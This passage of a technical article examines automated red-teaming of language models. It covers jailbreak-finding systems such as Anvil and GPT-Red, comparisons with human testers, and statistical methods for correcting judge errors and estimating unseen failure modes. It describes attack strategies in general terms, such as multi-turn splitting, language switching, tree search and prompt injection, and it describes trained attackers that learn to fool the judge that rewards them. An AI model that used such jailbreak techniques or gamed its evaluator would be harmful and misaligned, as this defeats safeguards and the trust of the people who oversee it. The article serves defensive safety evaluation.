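Anthropic also used Anvil to measure improvements to a defence against extracting a model's hidden reasoning. On a fixed set of replayed attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell nearly 80-fold, from 31.5% to 0.4%. When Anvil could adapt its attacks, it needed only about three times as many requests as before. For Opus 5.5, the number needed for half of Anvil's sessions to succeed rose from 2,631 to 9,003. Relying on the fixed attacks would have greatly overestimated how much the defence had improved.

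Anthropic could compare these results with real traffic, which few studies of automated attackers can do. The success rate of real attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Other safeguards improved over the same period, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole drop to Anvil.

### Whether Anvil needed training

Published descriptions of Anvil present it as a search attacker. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes it as a system that uses Claude, Anthropic's own model, to look for jailbreaks autonomously. 智东西 adds that Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and that researchers can give them initial strategies, such as splitting a request over several turns or asking in another language. Each session reads the target's replies and adjusts its next request. Neither account mentions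 changing the attacker's weights. Anthropic may have given the underlying model some training for this work, but none of the steps described requires it.

A developer with a strong enough model therefore seems able to outdo its human testers without training a pool of attackers. Much of the gain may come from better tools. Anvil succeeded at 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated system succeeded at 75 with a similar budget. The older system could back up in a conversation and retry, but had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies.

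Anvil still resembles a pool in that its sessions work independently and can start from different strategies. Their variety comes from instructions and chance, so if they all run on the same model, they may miss the same attacks no matter how many sessions are added. Anvil was also more successful with stronger Claude models, so a search that finds nothing this year may find something when a stronger model runs it.

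GPT-Red outperformed GPT-5.5 with identical tools, so training improved on search, at least on OpenAI's harder tasks. Nobody has published a comparison of Anvil with a trained attacker, or a sequence of trained attackers, on the same frozen target. Anthropic could run one by training Claude to attack a fixed classifier and counting how many of its successful strategies were missing from Anvil's records.

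Outsiders would struggle to copy Anvil with the public version of Claude. When Anthropic turned on the attacking model's safeguards, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, usually at the first request.

### How fair the comparisons with people are

The scenarios in OpenAI's test come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The entrants shared a $40,000 prize pool, about $86 each on average, and could choose which models to attack without knowing their names. GPT-5.1 was added partway through and received the fewest attempts. The people in OpenAI's comparison therefore had little reason to concentrate on GPT-5.1, the only model GPT-Red was attacking.

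The 13% human success rate against GPT-5.1 is very unlikely to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. People succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break in the competition, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against every other model in a larger share. Wallace and colleagues describe the human result as an average success rate, so it probably reflects how often a typical human-written attack worked. GPT-Red, by contrast, could test and revise its attack on GPT-5.1 before submitting it.

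GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still. Human entrants could also read the agent's response and revise before asking for a verdict, but they worked by hand through a web page, while GPT-Red could automate its search.

The scoring may have differed too. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer also met requirements such as hiding what had happened. For the more robust models, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that caused the harmful action passed this second check. OpenAI hasn't specified whether its version of the test included the check. If it counted the action alone, GPT-Red would have scored much lower under the original rules.

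The competition allowed only one turn, which suited GPT-Red. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that need a conversation with the target, which human attackers would find fairly easy, and weak at using images. A fairer test of overall ability would include both kinds of attack.

Anthropic's comparison used the same questions and classifiers for both sides, which removes some of these problems. But the time saved doesn't measure effort, because Anvil ran many sessions at once and the published results don't include how much computing power it used. Anvil also found more severe jailbreaks on average for the same number of requests, so its advantage didn't come only from sending more requests.

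The human results were sometimes easy to beat. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. On the remaining four, almost any success would have beaten the human testers. The 24 pairs also repeat the same eight questions on related classifiers, so they aren't independent tests.

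Scoring rules had an even larger effect in a cybersecurity comparison. Outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic disallowed nine of these, leaving two, because the experts had used less protected models to write or run some of the attack code, and its rules required the protected target model to do every step. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations under the same strict rule, each within three and a half hours. The strict rule is sensible for testing one model's safeguards, but real criminals can use other models too, so the experts' own count is a better measure of the practical danger.

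In a test on extracting hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while experts needed about 102,200. A first success depends heavily on luck, so Anvil's results after the same number of requests as the experts are more persuasive. By then it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks.

### More failures or different ones

The worst leaks Anvil found were about as severe as the worst the experts found. Anvil found leaks this severe sooner and on more tasks, but that doesn't show that it found a different kind of leak.

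In the biological-weapons test, Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the human and automated attacks into 54 strategies. Thirty appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample, and six only in Anvil's. The human sample therefore contained 48 strategies and Anvil's 36, even though Anvil had won 23 of the 24 pairs.

Anvil used its strategies more effectively than people did. It had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and the six that only it used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. Many of those 18 may therefore have been poor ideas that a good attacker would drop. But a weak attack can still reveal a weakness that someone else later exploits more effectively, and a developer would want to know about it.

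These counts are rough. They come from samples, so a strategy found on only one side may also occur in the other side's unsampled records. Claude did the sorting, and a different model might have grouped the strategies differently. Strategies also don't correspond one-to-one with failure modes, because several strategies can exploit the same fault in a classifier, and one strategy can exploit several faults.

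The competition suggests that a crowd might cover more ground than copies of one model because people start from more varied ideas. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest contained 63 attacks and broke 21 scenarios across nine models. Four of the five main groups each came entirely from one person.

OpenAI has published no similar count for GPT-Red. Its researchers have read the attacks and report that they vary widely, but the 84% and 0.05% figures don't measure how many different faults the attacks exploited. The company still employs human testers, who find attacks that GPT-Red misses. It has also begun giving GPT-Red attacks that people discover and asking for all the variations, so that people find new kinds of failure and GPT-Red finds more examples of each.

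## Counting what was found and estimating what was missed

Some of the successes a judge records are errors, and training an attacker tends to make these errors more common. Testers therefore need to check the judge before they count the target's failure modes or estimate how many they missed.

### Why trained attackers exploit the judge

An attacker's reward depends on the judge's verdict, so training reinforces a harmless answer that fools the judge as strongly as a real failure. Let θ be the true failure rate, *s* the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of real failures that it flags) and *f* its *false-positive rate* (the share of harmless answers that it flags). With a reward of 1 for each flagged answer, the expected reward is

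$$\theta s+(1-\theta)f.$$

Suppose one kind of attack makes the target fail 10% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% on the resulting answers. The attack's average reward is 0.108. Another attack never makes the target fail, but it elicits lurid fiction that the judge wrongly marks as a failure 60% of the time. Its average reward is 0.6, so training will favour it over the first.

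*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that attackers rewarded only for the judge's score drew answers that scored well but had drifted from the harmful request. The fix was to reward an attack only when it stayed close in meaning to the request, which a program can check before querying the target. This doesn't help when the judge scores an on-topic answer incorrectly.

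Padmakumar and colleagues saw little of this with their varied rubrics, but they found the opposite error. Even the trained attackers scored zero on some goals because the instructions had drifted from what the detector was designed to detect, so nothing about the target can be inferred from those zeros.

An untrained attacker can exploit a judge's errors if it makes enough attempts. Best-of-N sends the target up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer that the judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, sending all 10,000 copies has a 63% chance of producing a false success on a request that the target always handles safely.

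*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how much such errors matter. People labelled 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from five kinds of attack on four open models. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset in which half the answers were really harmful, and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The judges' overall accuracy is much higher, because the sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But an attack success rate counts flagged answers, so the judges' accuracy on those answers is the relevant figure.

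More accurate judges are harder to exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) trained models against judges in 12 pairings and found a correlation of −0.69 between the judge's initial accuracy and how badly the trained model eventually exploited it. The models were trained to solve problems rather than to attack another model, and with only 12 pairings the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from the effect of its lead over the model it was judging.

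Testers can also score the finished attacker with a judge that it never trained against. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) did this and had people check the verdicts. The people largely agreed with the automatic scores. A new judge catches only the errors that it doesn't share with the training judge, so the human check is more useful.

### The panel study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

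In a June 2026 study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacks used tree search, repeated rewriting, one-shot persuasion or fixed templates such as encodings. The attacker was an uncensored open model that had not been trained against either target, and a fast automatic scorer guided the searches. Three judges from different companies then re-examined every apparent success, which counted only if at least two of them rated the answer harmful.

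The panel confirmed 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. Tree search, the strongest attack, succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. Fixed templates succeeded in less than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each model. Success rates varied widely by subject. Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on 3.0% of requests about intellectual property and 27.6% of those about child safety.

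A later version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* discloses that one of the three judges had confirmed 99–100% of the answers it saw, so a success under the majority rule needed only one more vote. Franco replaced the panel with five newer judges, required four votes and added a third target, Fable 5.1. Tree search's success rate fell to 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

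The new panel's results also showed how unreliable a single scorer can be. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the scorer had flagged when repeated rewriting was used against Opus 4.8, so the scorer's count was more than six times too high by the panel's standard.

Franco kept every vote, so we can see how the results depend on the number of votes required. The table combines results from tree search and persuasion, the two attacks used on all three models.

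| Target | One vote | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every column, but Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 under the two lenient rules and better under the others. The rate for Opus 4.8 falls more than sevenfold from the first column to the last, although the answers are the same. Much of the drop into the last column comes from one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which called 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four called 58% to 67% harmful. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is also weaker because a newer attacker model wrote the attacks on that model.

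Nobody has checked the panel against human labels on a large scale. In a small sample read by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content, so a person skimming them would have mislabeled them. The panel also reviewed only the answers that the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false positives but couldn't recover harmful answers that the scorer had missed.

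Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from how often it gave no answer. It replied to 56.1% of the attempts in the table, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%), but persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.1%).

### Correcting the measured rate

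If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. The judge flags a share *m* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)*f* of all attempts, and solving for the true failure rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models used as judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates and notes that it assumes the judge is better than guessing, meaning that *s* is greater than *f*.

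Suppose the judge flags 5% of attempts as successful, with a false-positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 90%. The corrected success rate is 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3%. In 10,000 attempts, the model would fail about 230 times. The judge would flag 207 of those failures and 293 of the 9,770 harmless answers, so more than half of the 500 recorded successes would be false positives.

A small error in the false-positive rate *f* changes the corrected figure a lot. The figure would be 3.4% if *f* were 2%, 1.2% if it were 4%, and zero if it were 5%.

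People have to label some answers to estimate *s* and *f*, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With *n* attempts, *n*₀ labelled harmless answers and *n*₁ labelled harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}+\theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1}\right].$$

If people label 500 harmless and 100 harmful answers in the example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.1%, before the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add. Over 90% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate, so running a million attempts instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval, while labelling 5,000 harmless answers instead of 500 would cut its width by more than half.

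The correction still works if real failures are much rarer in the test than among the labelled answers, which is an advantage over several rival methods. But it assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both, and a trained attacker breaks this assumption. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers before training, and the attacker then learns a style that fools it 30% of the time without causing any real failures. The measured success rate is then 30%, and the formula raises it to 31%, although the true rate is zero.

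Testers can avoid this by estimating the error rates from a random sample of the finished attacker's own attacks, including answers the judge passed as well as answers it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction that multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. In the first example, that correction gives 2.1% instead of 2.3% because it leaves out the real failures the judge missed.

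Each attacker in a pool needs its own labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates to compare two models can introduce an error proportional to 1/(*s* − *f*), which is largest for weak judges. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, the corrected comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

The same thing can happen with attackers. Suppose attacker A causes real failures in 2% of attempts and attacker B in 1%, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers to A and 8% of those to B. If a tester corrects both results using the judge's error rates on A, the corrected failure rates are 2.0% for A and 6.7% for B, so B appears more than three times as strong as A even though it is weaker.

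### Five ways to count failure modes

Even a clean list of successes doesn't show how many different faults the attackers have found. Researchers use at least five measures of variety.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | How far apart the attacks' encodings are on average | A change of wording, length or subject can look like a new technique |
| Clusters | The number of groups of similar attacks | The number depends on the cut-off for similarity and on how many attacks the tester collects |
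| Strategy labels | The techniques that a person or a model recognises | The labeller may overlook an unfamiliar technique or split one fault into several |
| Benchmark categories | The kinds of harm in the answers | Many techniques used on one subject count only once |
| Held-out attacks | How well a copy patched against the pool's attacks resists other attacks | The result depends on the method of patching and on which attacks the tester held out |

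Some published measures combine these. *PIPETTE*, for example, estimates coverage from how well a dictionary of known strategies explains attacks it was not trained on. Tava's ADR measures embedding distance.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two pools each contain ten successful attacks. Pool A uses one technique on two very different subjects, with five attacks on each. Attacks are 0.1 apart if they share a subject and 0.9 apart if they don't. Pool B uses five techniques on one subject, with two attacks per technique. Attacks are 0.1 apart if they share a technique and 0.5 apart if they don't.

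| Measure | Pool A | Pool B | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between attacks | 0.54 | 0.46 | A |
| Clusters, joining attacks less than 0.3 apart | 2 | 5 | B |
| Clusters, joining attacks less than 0.6 apart | 2 | 1 | A |
| Strategies | 1 | 5 | B |
| Harm categories | 2 | 1 | A |

A test with held-out attacks could favour either pool, depending on whether those attacks use new techniques or cover new subjects. Pool A has found more failure modes if the failures occur because the target lacks safety training on certain subjects. If they occur because certain techniques defeat the target's refusals on any subject, pool B has found more.

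Average distance is also a flawed measure of coverage because it can fall when a tester adds an attacker to a pool, which coverage never does. If a tester adds ten more attacks on pool A's first subject, the average drops from 0.54 to 0.42, although the pool still contains every earlier attack. The greedy guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a pool chosen to maximise average distance.

Counting the broad categories in which a model fails stops being informative once attackers have succeeded in all of them. In Franco's June study, both models failed at least once in each of the ten categories, so they scored the same on this count even though Opus 4.8 had more than twice as many confirmed failures. The 55 subcategories were more informative. The revised version found that Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as exploit development, while Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation.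 Tree search and persuasion never succeeded against either Fable model on the technical requests.

Held-out attacks come closest to measuring whether repairing the discovered failures prevents others, which is what a developer wants to know. They also take the most work, because testers have to patch a copy of the target for each pool. A comparison that takes less work is to count techniques and harm categories separately, using the same number of successful attacks from each pool. The numbers need to match because a larger sample will usually contain more kinds of attack even if the attacker is no more varied.

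### What no failures in 3,000 attempts means

If an attacker succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it never succeeds in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 3,000 attempts, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. A tester who sees no successful attacks in 3,000 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attacker's success rate is below about 0.1%. For other numbers of attempts, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

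This limit applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. A program that sent one harmless greeting 3,000 times would produce the same 0.1% limit. A learned attacker gives only a lower bound on what the best attacker could do, so the target may fail more often against a stronger one.

The limit also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the true rate could be as high as 0.2%.

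Attempts are often less independent than they look. Suppose the tester used 100 instructions and made 30 attempts with each. If the target always responds to a given instruction in the same way, the test contains only 100 independent observations, and the limit is about 3%. Attempts made during training can't be used to calculate the limit, because the attacker keeps changing. The tester has to freeze the attacker and then collect a fresh sample.

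If ten frozen attackers each fail in all 3,000 attempts, the 0.1% limit holds for any one of them chosen in advance. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, the tester has to allow for ten chances of being wrong, which raises the limit to about 0.18%.

Very low rates still matter when people make many attempts. At 0.05%, the rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's direct injections, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent attempts is

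$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 39\%.$$

A model that fails about once in every 2,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 attempts. It would have a 22% chance of getting through a 3,000-attempt test without failing.

### Estimating the failure modes not yet seen

When attackers do find failures, the number of modes seen only once gives some indication of how many remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this idea during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. If a tester draws *n* successful attacks at random and exactly *N*₁ failure modes appear once, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success belongs to an unseen mode is

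$$\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose each success belongs to mode *m* with probability *q*_m. The chance that the mode appears exactly once in *n* draws is *nq*_m(1 − *q*_m)^(*n*−1). Adding this up over all modes and dividing by *n* gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n}=\sum_m q_m(1-q_m)^{n-1}.$$

Each term on the right is the chance that the first *n* − 1 draws miss mode *m* and draw *n* hits it. The sum is therefore the chance that draw *n* yields a new mode, which is almost the same as the chance that draw *n* + 1 does.

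If 400 successful attacks include 12 failure modes that appear only once, about 3% of further successes should belong to new modes. Those successes could belong to one new mode or to hundreds, and the estimate doesn't indicate how harmful the new modes are. Sorting the failures more finely raises the estimate because it creates more modes that appear only once, and isolated errors by the judge have the same effect.

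The derivation assumes that every draw is independent and comes from the same distribution. Adaptive attackers violate this in ways that bias the estimate in opposite directions:

- A search attacker that finds a success often produces many variations of it. Modes that would have appeared once then appear several times, so the estimate is too low.
- An attacker rewarded for novelty avoids modes that it has already found. If it visits every mode exactly once, the estimate is 100% even when nothing is left to find.
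- An attacker that narrows during training may find several modes early and then repeat one of them thousands of times. The combined record describes neither the early attacker nor the finished one.

Freezing the attacker and sampling from it independently solves these problems, but the estimate then applies only to that attacker. If the attacker has narrowed to three common modes, none of them appears exactly once in the sample, so the estimate is zero. That may be quite accurate for this attacker, which will rarely find anything else, but a different attacker could find a new mode immediately.

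For a pool of attackers, it makes more sense to treat each attacker as one draw. Suppose a tester trains ten attackers separately with the same method and finds six failure modes that were each triggered by only one attacker. By the same reasoning, an eleventh attacker should find about 0.6 new modes on average. This estimate accounts for differences between training runs, which repeated sampling from one attacker doesn't capture. It doesn't work when testers train each attacker to differ from the previous one, because the attackers are then neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. It also doesn't account for modes that the training method never finds.

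The overlap between two different searches gives another estimate of how many strategies were missed. In Anthropic's test on biological weapons, the human sample contained 48 strategies and Anvil's contained 36, with 30 in common, so Anvil found 30/48 of the human strategies. If it also found that share of all strategies, there are 36 × 48/30 in total, or about 58, and about four are in neither sample. However, people and Anvil probably found the same easy strategies, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

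### Forecasting rare failures

A failure rate of 0.05% could mean that every prompt works once in 2,000 tries, or that one prompt in 2,000 works every time. Someone who sends 1,000 fresh prompts has the same 39% chance of success in both cases. But in the second case, anyone who finds a working prompt can reuse it and share it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences between prompts to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a prompt that the target always refuses in a small test may have an elicitation probability of one in a million. They then estimate how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts.

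The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as *p* rises. For many distributions, the theory of extreme values predicts that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

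For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a failure, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase halves it again, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test that drew one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have recorded no failures.

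Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

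The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

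Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful sentence, which a developer can compute without sampling answers. A target can give the same information in many other words, so this probability understates the risk. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key terms. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes far more computation, though testers can reduce it by dropping prompts that clearly won't be among the ten highest.

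The forecasts could also help a tester decide which attacker should get more of the budget. Jones and colleagues compared a model that could write many prompts with a better one that used 10 to 100 times as much of the budget per prompt. Their method identified the more productive choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the method was right 79% of the time.

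All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of prompts, by up to a factor of 1,000, and their simulated misusers didn't adapt to the target's answers. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so the result also depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample. A small sample may contain none from the dangerous end of the distribution.

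A tester can meet the main assumption by freezing an attacker and drawing independent prompts from it. The forecast then applies to a larger campaign by that attacker, but further training changes the distribution of prompts. If the next attacker in the pool learns a technique that the earlier one never used, the earlier one's prompts give no basis for predicting how often that technique will work.
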